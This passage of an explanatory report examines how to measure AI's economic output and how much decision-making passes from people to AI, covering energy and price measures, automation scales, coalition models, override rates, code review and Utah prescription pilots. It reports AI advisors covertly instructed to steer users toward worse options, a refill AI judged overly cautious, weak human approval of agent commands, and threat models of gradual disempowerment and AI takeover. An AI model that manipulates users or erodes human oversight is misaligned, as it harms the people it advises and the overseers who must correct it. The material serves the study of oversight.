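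Growth in tokens can be just as misleading. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens Google processed grew about tenfold in a year, as did an estimate of the total for all companies. Some of that growth must reflect more work. But if people switch from asking a chatbot questions to running agents that reread long files, the total will rise steeply even if they end up with the same number of reports.

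Token use is somewhat related to value, since it generally rose with pay in Anthropic's June 2026 report. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists are paid nearly three times as much. If every conversation replaced the same amount of working time, a token would be worth nearly 60 times as much in a pharmacist's conversation as in a statistical assistant's. A pharmacist's question about whether two drugs interact may need only a short answer, even when the answer is very important, while cleaning a large table of data takes many tokens.

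### Value per joule

Energy is easier to compare across models than tokens, because a joule is the same on every chip. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, measured how much economic value AI produces with it. They gave five models 220 of the professional assignments from GDPval and recorded the energy that the processors and memory used, including during waits and failed attempts. Another language model then judged whether each result was at least as good as an expert's. Their main measure is:

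Net value per joule = (Y · H · W − C) / E

Y is 1 if the AI's work is at least as good as the expert's and 0 otherwise. H is the hours the expert took, W is the median hourly wage in that occupation, C is the cost of running the AI, and E is the energy used. The researchers divide the average net value over many assignments by the average energy. A companion measure, time saved per joule, is Y · (H − L) / E, where L is the time the AI took.

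The average assignment given to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, produced $74.19 of value, cost $1.92 to run, and used 0.43 megajoules. That works out at $168 per megajoule. The energy used was about 0.12 kWh, or a fifth of the physical work a labourer does in a day.

| Model | Energy per assignment (megajoules) | Net value per assignment | Net value per megajoule |
|---|---|---|---|
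| GLM 5.2 | 0.430 | $72 | $168 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.516 | $64 | $123 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.097 | $41 | $418 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.137 | $38 | $276 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.103 | $35 | $336 |

GLM used more than four times as much energy as Gemma but produced less than twice as much value. Qwen used the most energy but came second. GPT-OSS 120B cost about the same to run as GLM and took about the same time but used 68% less energy, so a comparison based on energy can also differ from one based on cost.

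The hardware comparison gives an even stronger reason not to measure AI's work by its electricity use. Zeinali and colleagues ran Qwen on one H100 chip and then on eight. The eight chips used 3.24 times as much energy, finished only 22% sooner, and produced nearly the same value. All eight drew power throughout, even while they passed data to one another or waited for another program to respond.

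The value produced per unit of electricity also depends on the kind of work. With GLM, a megajoule produced $524 of net value in software development but $40 in office and administrative support. A data centre that switched from office support to software development could therefore produce about 13 times as much net value with the same electricity.

The value also depends on whose work the AI has to match. The figures above come from comparisons with experts who worked without AI. Zeinali and colleagues also compared GLM with experts who used AI. Those experts took about 23% less time on average, and GLM matched their work only about half as often as it matched the work of the unaided experts.

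| Expert whose work GLM had to match | Expert whose hours set the value | Net value per megajoule |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | $168 |
| Without AI | With AI | $85 |
| With AI | Without AI | $69 |
| With AI | With AI | $50 |

Between the first row and the last, GLM's net value per megajoule falls by 70% and the time it saves per megajoule falls by 65%, even though its work, running costs and energy use are the same in every row. Some of the gap may come from differences between the experts, because different people produced the two sets of expert work. But a fall makes sense, because AI saves less when it replaces a fast worker than when it replaces a slower one. If experts keep getting more help from AI, the measured value of an AI working alone could fall even though the AI is as good as before.

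Failed attempts lower the value of a joule in a similar way. When GLM had four tries at each assignment and needed only one success, value rose by 26%, to $93.42, but energy use roughly quadrupled, so net value fell to $49 per megajoule. Someone would also have to find the successful attempt, and the study doesn't include the cost of their time.

The study's dollar values are what an expert would earn for the hours, whether or not a customer would pay that much for the result, so they aren't GDP, despite the study's title. The AI judge also agreed with human experts in only 23 of 32 comparisons. The $168 figure is therefore rough. The comparison between one chip and eight is more trustworthy because it uses the same model, assignments and judge.

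### Falling prices

Spending is an attractive measure because people don't usually pay for tokens they don't want. But the price of AI falls so quickly that changes in spending over time are hard to interpret. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

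Some prices have fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, o3 cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 0.04 cents per question, a 750-fold drop. A 13-fold drop each year would have cut the price only about 47-fold over that period.

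Suppose a firm spends $100,000 on AI in one year, and the price of the work it needs then falls 13-fold each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, if the AI does the same work | $100,000 | $7,700 | $590 |
| Amount of AI work, if spending stays the same | 1 | 13 | 169 |
| Amount of AI work, if spending doubles each year | 1 | 26 | 676 |

An economist who looked only at spending would conclude from the first row that the firm had almost stopped using AI. In the second row, she would see no change, even though the amount of AI work grew 169-fold.

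The usual remedy is to adjust spending for the fall in prices, as statisticians do for inflation. But the result can easily depend more on the adjustment than on the spending data. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Over three years, a fivefold yearly fall divides the price by 125 and a 13-fold yearly fall divides it by about 2,200, so the choice of rate changes the estimated growth in AI's work by a factor of nearly 18.

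Buyers also don't stick to a given level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the most advanced models rose three- to 18-fold a year, even as older levels of performance became cheaper. A firm that always uses the newest model could therefore spend more every year on the same number of tasks. It might get better results, or it might be paying for ability the tasks don't need.

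Anthropic's spending shows how badly adjusting for falling prices can overstate growth in the work AI does. The company spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Adjusting that 92-fold increase for prices that fell 13-fold a year for three years turns it into a 200,000-fold increase. This can't be read as growth in the work Anthropic's models do, because the company has spent much of the money on training and on running more demanding models.

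The same difficulty affects Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP", which grew by 145% in money terms and by about 2,600% after adjustment. Those figures imply that prices fell by a factor of 11 in one year, so most of the measured growth comes from the adjustment rather than from higher spending.

If the cost of the parcel depot's AI dispatcher fell 13-fold each year, it would drop from $10 a day to 77 cents after one year and 6 cents after two, but the dispatcher would still choose all 50 routes.

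## How can one tell whether a person or a machine made a decision?

A bank officer may sign every loan while a computer's score determines nearly all of the decisions, so a signature is poor evidence of who decided. To find out, we can split the decision into steps, see whether a person or a machine performs each one, and test whether the outcome would change if the person's judgment or the machine's output were different.

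### The steps of a decision

A full decision has seven steps: setting the aim, finding the options, ranking them, choosing one, approving the choice, carrying it out and reviewing the result. A person choosing lunch can do all this in seconds, but in organisations people and machines often divide the steps.

| Step | Hiring with AI screening | Blocking a suspicious card payment |
|---|---|---|
| Set the aim | Manager | Bank staff |
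| Find the options | AI, which picks 5 of 200 applicants | Bank staff (allow or block) |
| Rank them | AI | AI |
| Choose | Recruiter | AI |
| Approve | Manager | Nobody |
| Carry out | Recruiter | AI |
| Review | Manager | Bank staff, if the customer complains |

A recruiter chooses whom to hire, but only after an AI has rejected 195 applicants and left her four to reject. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes the same situation for credit officers who study a risk score and procurement directors who see a ranked list of suppliers.

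Governments often require a person to make the final decision, but automating an earlier step can restrict that person's choice, as the blogger benjosaur explains in *Does the human still make the decision?*. When a government consults the public about a new law, it may receive far more replies than officials can easily read. If AI sorts the replies by theme, officials still choose the policy, but different themes might have led them to a different one. Automating a step that leaves no room for judgment, such as pasting a report into an email, doesn't restrict the later choice in this way.

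People can also keep the early steps and hand over most of the later ones, as Anthropic found in its study of Claude Code sessions.

### Scales of automation

In *Automation and Management* (1958), James Bright of Harvard Business School set out 17 levels of mechanisation, ordered by where the machine's control comes from.

| Levels | Source of control | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The worker | Bare hands, a hammer, an electric drill, a hand-controlled lathe |
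| 5–8 | A mechanism with a fixed pattern | A machine that repeats the same cycle |
| 9–17 | Something the machine measures | A machine that rejects parts of the wrong size, or adjusts itself as it works |

Workers supply the power only at the first two levels. A measure of physical work therefore can't distinguish an electric drill, at level 3, from a machine at level 17, which anticipates what the work will require and adjusts for it.

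Twenty years later, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed ten levels of automation in a study of remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Most later writers use a shortened version:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
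| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when a person does nothing. If a loan officer goes home early, a level 5 system stops lending, while a level 6 system approves every loan it has suggested.

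A single rating of how automated a decision is doesn't show which steps the machine performs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore rated four stages separately, each on a range from fully manual to fully automatic: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. Hiring software that gathers and ranks applications without any help, but leaves the choice to a recruiter, would score high on the first two stages and low on the others, while the system that blocks card payments would score high on all four.

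The four stages don't include setting the aim or reviewing the result, so a system could score high on all of them while people kept control of its purpose. The ratings also describe how a system is supposed to work, which can differ from how people use it. Two officers could use the same level 5 system, with one studying each loan for ten minutes and the other clicking "approve" without reading.

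### Formal and real authority

A distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) describes the difference between those two officers. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority belongs to whoever's judgment prevails.

They modelled a manager who has the right to choose a project and a subordinate who can only recommend one. Studying the projects takes effort, and some would be disastrous, so a manager who hasn't studied them won't pick one at random. If her subordinate's interests are close enough to her own, she does better to accept the recommendation. Suppose she studies a fraction m of the cases, and the subordinate has a recommendation in a fraction s of them. If the two are independent:

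Subordinate's real authority = (1 − m) × s

Aghion and Tirole wrote the formula for people, but it also works for a machine that makes recommendations. A bank's scoring system makes a recommendation on every loan application, so s is 1. If a loan officer studies 20% of the applications and signs the rest unread, the system has real authority over 80% of them. If the bank then doubles her workload and she has time to study only 10%, the system's real authority rises to 90%, even though nobody has changed the rules or the software.

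### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

Real authority is hard to observe, but an organisation's rules at least show whose agreement a decision requires. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, presents a way to track this. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn members' preferences into a single choice.

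A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement settles an outcome whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. In a committee of five that votes by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four are also decisive, but one of their votes is unnecessary. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) calls a member who forms a decisive coalition alone a dictator.

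Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or how the power to settle outcomes is spread among possible groups
- the size of minimal coalitions
- the composition of minimal coalitions, or how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems

The committee of five has ten minimal coalitions of three members each. Replacing people with AI systems one at a time changes the coalitions' composition surprisingly quickly.

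| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first AI member has only a fifth of the votes, but it reduces the number of possible three-person majorities from ten to four. With three AI members, people can't pass anything without AI support, and the AI systems can pass whatever they agree on. This count treats the three systems as independent. If they are copies of one model, they will usually vote alike, so their majority would be more dependable than a majority of three people.

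Moon and Boudreaux think people could lose control through three pathways. One is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems get votes. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the committee shrinks from five people to three, a minimal coalition shrinks from three members to two, even though no AI has a vote.

The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI chooses the options people see. Suppose the committee again consists of five people, but an AI reduces 20 proposals to three before each meeting. All ten minimal coalitions still consist entirely of people, so the three metrics don't change. They would change only if we counted shortlisting as a separate decision, for which the AI alone is a decisive coalition. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this pathway the most subtle, because people wouldn't know about the options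 they never saw. He and Moon recommend that researchers test specifically for it.

The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a society is from that state. But a military junta that settled every question would also meet this condition, so it identifies concentrated power, not specifically power held by AI. Telling the two apart requires knowing who or what is in the coalition.

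### A bank hands over its small loans

A hypothetical bank receives 1,000 loan applications a month. At first, it approves a loan only if its scoring system and its loan officer both agree. The minimal coalition for approval is therefore the system and the officer together. Either can refuse a loan alone, so each is a minimal coalition for refusal.

The bank then lets the system alone decide on loans below $10,000, which make up 800 of the 1,000 applications.

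| | All loans, before | Small loans, after | Large loans, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agreement approves a loan | System and officer | System | System and officer |
| Size of minimal coalition | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| People in it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Who can refuse a loan | System or officer | System | System or officer |

The share of applications that need a person's approval falls from 100% to 20%. If small loans average $3,000 and large ones $48,000, the 20% that still need approval account for 80% of the money, so the choice of weights matters here as it did at the parcel depot.

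The officer no longer belongs to any coalition for small loans, but the bank's directors may still belong to one. If they can lower the $10,000 limit whenever they like, people still control how much the system decides. A full account of the bank would need a separate row for the decision about where to set the limit.

The table also has a more important gap, which is that it can't show whether the person actually reviews the loans. Before the change, she is in every coalition that approves a loan, and she would be even if she signed everything unread. Coalitions worked out from an organisation's rules measure formal authority, so evidence of real authority has to come from elsewhere.

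### Override rates and planted errors

The simplest evidence is the override rate, the share of a machine's recommendations that the responsible person changes. Boudreaux suggests tracking it over time, along with how much time people have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

Suppose that, before the bank handed over its small loans, the officer changed 20 of the system's 1,000 recommendations a month, a rate of 2%. She may have studied every application and found that the system was nearly always right, or she may have accepted most of the recommendations without checking them. The override rate alone doesn't show which she did.

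We can separate the two by planting errors. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending overseers cases they should flag and checking whether they do. The bank could mix in 50 applications with recommendations it knows are wrong, such as approvals for people whose stated income is impossible. It would count the officer's changes to these separately from the 20 she makes to real applications.

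| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | Real errors implied by 20 overrides | Real errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 22 | 2 |
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 100 | 80 |

The third column shows the 20 overrides divided by the catch rate. If the officer catches 45 of the 50 planted errors, the system is good and she catches almost all of its mistakes. If she catches only 10, the system is making about 100 mistakes a month and she is approving 80 of them. We would also expect 10 out of 50 from the officer who studies a fifth of the applications carefully and signs the rest.

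These estimates assume that all her overrides were correct and that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones. She also caught 10 of only 50 planted errors, so her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, and the number of real errors anywhere from about 60 to 180. The sample is too small to show how bad the system is, but it clearly rules out a careful officer who catches 90% of errors.

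The bank would also need to plant some correct recommendations that look suspicious. Otherwise an officer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

A reader's comment on the same proposal points out that planted errors mostly test for failures somebody expected. They also miss failures caused by the organisation. An officer may spot a mistake but stay silent for fear of liability, or report it and wait weeks for a response.

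A single test can also go out of date. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automated systems weakens the skills people need to oversee them. If the officer's override rate fell from 2% to 1% over three years, the system might have improved, or she might have become worse at catching its errors. Repeating the test each year would help show which.

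Skill seems to affect how much people check an AI's work. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, had 20 professionals use the same AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant they finished less. The sample is small, but the result suggests that delegation shouldn't be judged by the amount of work completed.

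### Decisions without a right answer

Planted errors work as a test only when someone knows the right answer. Many important decisions have several defensible answers, so no recommendation is clearly an error. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) tested this kind of decision by using a coin flip to choose the AI's recommendation.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to help them evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst made four choices about the method, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, and then recommended expanding or ending the programme. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options Claude Code would favour. Claude Code made an honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't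 know about the coin flips.

Analysts would have agreed with the agent half the time if it had had no influence, but on the four choices of method they agreed 86% of the time. An analyst was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Analysts who had already taken a side were still 53 points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other option.

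The agent's opinion on the final recommendation had much less effect, about 17 points, which could be due to chance. But its opinions on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent influenced the conclusion mostly through the steps before it, which is the problem benjosaur described.

Asking the analysts would not have revealed this. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

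The trial has some weaknesses. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the task took about an hour and that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The analysts also had little reason to argue, because the client was fictional and both options were reasonable. They might resist more if their own money or reputation were at stake. But the 72-point effect is very large, and the late registration is unlikely to explain much of it.

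Another method is to record people's opinions before and after they get advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and then consulted an AI advisor. Some advisors had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, and they raised the odds that people preferred a worse option about five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 87% of the people who consulted one kind of misleading advisor still called it helpful. The figure was 79% for a version trained in persuasion techniques and 97.5% for the neutral advisor.

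A bank could also use this method by having its loan officer write down her decision on each loan before seeing the score. If she then changed her mind in most of the cases where the two differed, the score would have most of the real authority, however confident she felt about her final choice.

### Does delegation mean losing power?

Even if these tests show that machines make many of an organisation's decisions, people may not have lost power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a world where everyone uses AI to write all their code. Programmers would make fewer decisions about code, but they might be happy to have the work done. A business owner who hires a good manager also makes fewer decisions, and she may get more of what she wants as a result. Boudreaux himself says that AI has increased his agency in many ways, because he can now build apps and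 simulations that he never thought he could.

By this argument, what matters is whether outcomes still depend on what people want. The essay *human empowerment in an ai society* defines disempowerment to require that humans "or human-endorsed values" lose causal influence over decisions. A machine that reliably carried out its owner's wishes wouldn't cause disempowerment in this sense, even if it made every choice.

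Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people get much of what they want today partly because the economy and the state need them. People influence these systems openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being necessary. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and skilled work has reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. If it could instead live on taxes from AI companies' profits, it would have much less reason to do so. Each act of delegation to AI may therefore give people exactly what they asked for while reducing the leverage that made these systems respond to them.

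Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could simply stop delegating. A firm that insisted on checking every AI decision would be slower than its rivals and might go out of business. Each firm would delegate voluntarily, but the overall result might be one nobody had chosen.

Prosperity would not prove that people were still in control. People could become richer while their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little power within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to get even food and shelter, because AI systems could outbid them for land and energy.

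This reply is a forecast, and much of it depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. People who aren't economically necessary can also keep considerable influence. Pensioners do little paid work, for instance, yet few governments dare to cut their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on their children's work.

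Even so, their argument exposes a weakness in the objection. People getting what they want now is poor evidence that they have power, because it doesn't show what would happen if they wanted something else. The business owner keeps her power over the manager as long as she can dismiss him and run the firm some other way. Boudreaux says dismissing AI might be harder because people may no longer have the skills to take over, removing AI from many connected systems would be costly, and in the extreme case the AI systems themselves would have to agree.

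Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. The bank, for example, could switch off the scoring system for a day and see how many loans its officers can assess, and how well. If they can handle only a few, the directors still have the right to take the decisions back but can't do so in practice.

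## How much decision-making has passed to AI?

Nobody has a good estimate of the share of the economy's decisions that AI makes. The fullest evidence comes from programming, where AI agents make most of the detailed choices and people approve nearly everything the agents ask to do. In a Utah trial, AI has begun to write prescriptions, and doctors are due to approve fewer of them in advance as the trial goes on.

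### The same task with more delegation

Anthropic's June 2026 ratings measure how much people leave to Claude's judgment. Claude itself assigned the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. They were higher in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average difference was 0.37 points, and for short programs it was 0.53.

People use Claude Code for a different mix of work than chat, which explains about a third of the difference. Anthropic attributes the other two-thirds, about 0.25 points, to people delegating more on the same tasks. AI's task share doesn't change when a writer moves from chat to Claude Code. A list of tasks would record one blog post written with AI whether it took the usual 13 rounds of messages in chat or a single prompt in Claude Code. But in chat she can reject a headline or ask for a better example as she goes, while in Claude Code, Claude makes those choices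 unless her prompt covers them.

Better models explain only part of the gap. Opus, Anthropic's more capable model family, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chats. Among conversations with the less capable Sonnet models alone, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Product design therefore seems to matter, although people who choose Claude Code may also be more eager to delegate. The scores compare two products over the same period, so they are evidence that delegation rose over time only to the extent that people moved from chat to Claude Code.

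The ratings are also limited because Claude can count a person's messages but can't measure how much she decided. One writer's single prompt might set out the argument, sources and tone of a blog post, while another's 13 messages might all ask Claude to "make it better". Claude also can't determine whether a writer would have made the choices Claude made if she had worked alone. Changing the rating model could also change the scores, as it did with Anthropic's automation shares.

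### Does more computing mean more delegation?

Kinds of output that leave more to Claude's judgment also tend to use more tokens. Anthropic found a correlation of 0.68 between the two in chat, so a linear fit would account for a bit less than half (0.46) of the variation between kinds of output. A firm whose token use rose because it switched from translating documents to building apps would probably be delegating more decisions too.

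The correlation is between averages for each kind of output, though, so it may not hold within any one kind. For example, translating a 300-page manual takes far more tokens than translating a letter, but Claude has hardly any more freedom per page.

Higher token use can come with more human involvement. Conversations about the work of the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those about the work of the worst-paid third. In the best-paid group, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Together these explain nearly all of the difference (1.34 × 1.53 = 2.05), and the extra turns contributed more than the longer answers.

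Counting an agent's actions has a similar problem, because the count can rise with the user's expertise as well as with delegation. In its study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. Prompts from experts also led to 12 actions on average, compared with five for novices, although experts give more precise instructions. Compute is therefore a weak clue to how much people delegate, and it doesn't show how important the decisions are, since an AI can refuse someone a mortgage in one token.

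### Approving an agent's actions

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file, but many users turned this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

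Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information. But 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and the data don't show how many mistakes people failed to notice.

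Claude Code users approved 97% of its requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This fits the earlier finding that people keep most of the planning decisions and leave execution to Claude.

An approval rate of 97% could just mean that most commands were harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Still, the result suggests that many people who approve an agent's actions have formal but little real authority over those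 actions.

Anthropic used these findings to justify a new default. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have run in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Claude does the same programming as before, but a machine now approves its actions instead of a person. This transfers much less decision-making in practice than it appears to, because people were already approving almost everything.

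*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without looking closely. The freedom developers gave their agents also varied more between developers than between activities, which is a reason not to infer how much they delegate from a list of tasks. The sample came from LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not apply to all developers.

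Agents also influence which decisions reach a person. In 35% of the cases where Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches. If it had picked one and carried on, the user might never have known there was a choice.

### Who reviews AI-written code?

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code through a "pull request", which other people can review before somebody merges it into the main version. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub and found that 61% had no recorded review. Many changes written by people get no review either, so the study also compared AI agents' pull requests with people's in the same projects. The table shows the study's results, recalculated as shares of all pull requests.

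| Review recorded | Written by AI agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| By AI only | 41% | 35% |
| By at least one person | 30% | 31% |

In these projects, a person was about as likely to review an agent's pull request as a colleague's. But 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 2% on pull requests written by people. The figures include pull requests that nobody merged, and they don't count it as a review when a developer read the code on her own computer before submitting it.

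Some evidence suggests that people have become more careful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 34% of projects with agent-written pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, but 13% did in February 2026. In projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For changes by people, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type. So people appear to decide which of the agents' changes need attention. However, humans may not be doing the additional reviews. In Duma and colleagues' data, most of the agents' pull requests that were reviewed were reviewed only by AI.

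Projects still decide whether to merge code after AI has reviewed it. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45% of the pull requests reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people. People may have improved the code they reviewed or chosen to review more promising pull requests. Reviewing can take more effort when AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

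### Prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes acne treatments. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face, and the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The AI's task stays the same throughout the pilot, but the doctors' role changes in three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

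| Stage | Approval before the patient gets the prescription | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each one | Not specified |
| Up to 500 patients | None | A physician reviews every case, at least weekly |
| Later patients | None | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus any case with a side effect or an escalation |

Suppose the second stage ends with the 500th patient, the pilot reaches 2,000 patients, and each gets one prescription. The AI writes all 2,000, so its share of that task is 100% throughout. Physicians approve 100 in advance (5%), review another 400 afterwards, and sample 150 of the remaining 1,500. They review about a third of the prescriptions in all, but in most of those cases the patient may already be using the medicine by the time of the review.

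Sampling also makes it easy to miss rare mistakes. If the AI writes 200 prescriptions in a month and four are wrong, a random sample of 20 will miss all four about two-thirds of the time. A wrong prescription that causes a side effect should still get a review, but one that doesn't work might not.

People still set the rules. The AI can prescribe only topical treatments, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that clinicians handle anything else. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The agreement rate could be inflated, because the physicians judge a prescription that the AI has already written, and the analysts in the coin-flip experiment tended to follow their agent's suggestions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between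 the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's output.

An earlier Utah pilot shows that decisions don't always pass to AI on schedule. Doctronic's AI handles renewals of 191 common drugs, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. The AI had no formal authority because doctors had to authorise every renewal, although the company's co-founder said that "the AI is still doing all the work".

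Doctronic's results also show that physicians disagreed with the AI on about 15 of every 100 renewal requests, more often because it was too strict than because it was too lenient. The AI recommended renewing 72, and physicians agreed with about 66 of those. It referred the other 28 to a clinician, and physicians thought about nine of these referrals were overly cautious. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more requests, so physicians' judgments on past cases could shape decisions they never see.

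Critics expect the doctors' role to shrink. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, warned that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That accurately describes Nolla's third stage. Whether it is a problem depends on how often the AI is wrong and how quickly somebody would notice.

### Securities trading and consumer credit

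Software was placing trades and scoring loan applications long before language models existed. In both fields, software's share of decisions depends heavily on whether we count transactions, money or the rules people set.

Suppose a pension fund manager decides to buy a million shares, and a program splits the order into 5,000 small trades, choosing the time and price of each. The manager chooses what to buy and how much, while the program affects only the price the fund pays, probably by a small fraction. But counting transactions would attribute 5,000 decisions to the program and one to the manager, and measuring by money would attribute the entire purchase to the program. If software at another firm also chose which shares to buy, a total based on the number or value of trades would count both firms' trades as "algorithmic", even though people at the second firm had handed over far more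 of the decision-making.

AI agents now trade too, but there is little evidence of how much. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents using Claude and found a group in which the agents traded cryptocurrency for profit. Claude rated these actions 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy. The rating doesn't measure how much money the agents traded, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

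Suppose a lender receives 10,000 credit card applications, and its software approves 6,000, rejects 3,000 and refers 1,000 to staff. The software decides 90% of the applications, but it approves anyone who scores above a cut-off that staff chose. With a single decision to raise the cut-off, staff could turn 500 of the approvals into refusals.

That control has limits. If a statistical model calculates the scores, staff who set the cut-off decide roughly how many people get a card, but the model largely decides which people. A trading program can make thousands of trades before anyone could review one, so people have to control it mostly in advance, for example by capping how much it can lose. To compare the two fields fairly, researchers would need to know how many transactions went through without human approval, how much money those transactions involved, and who could change the rules.

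### Dashboards and missing data

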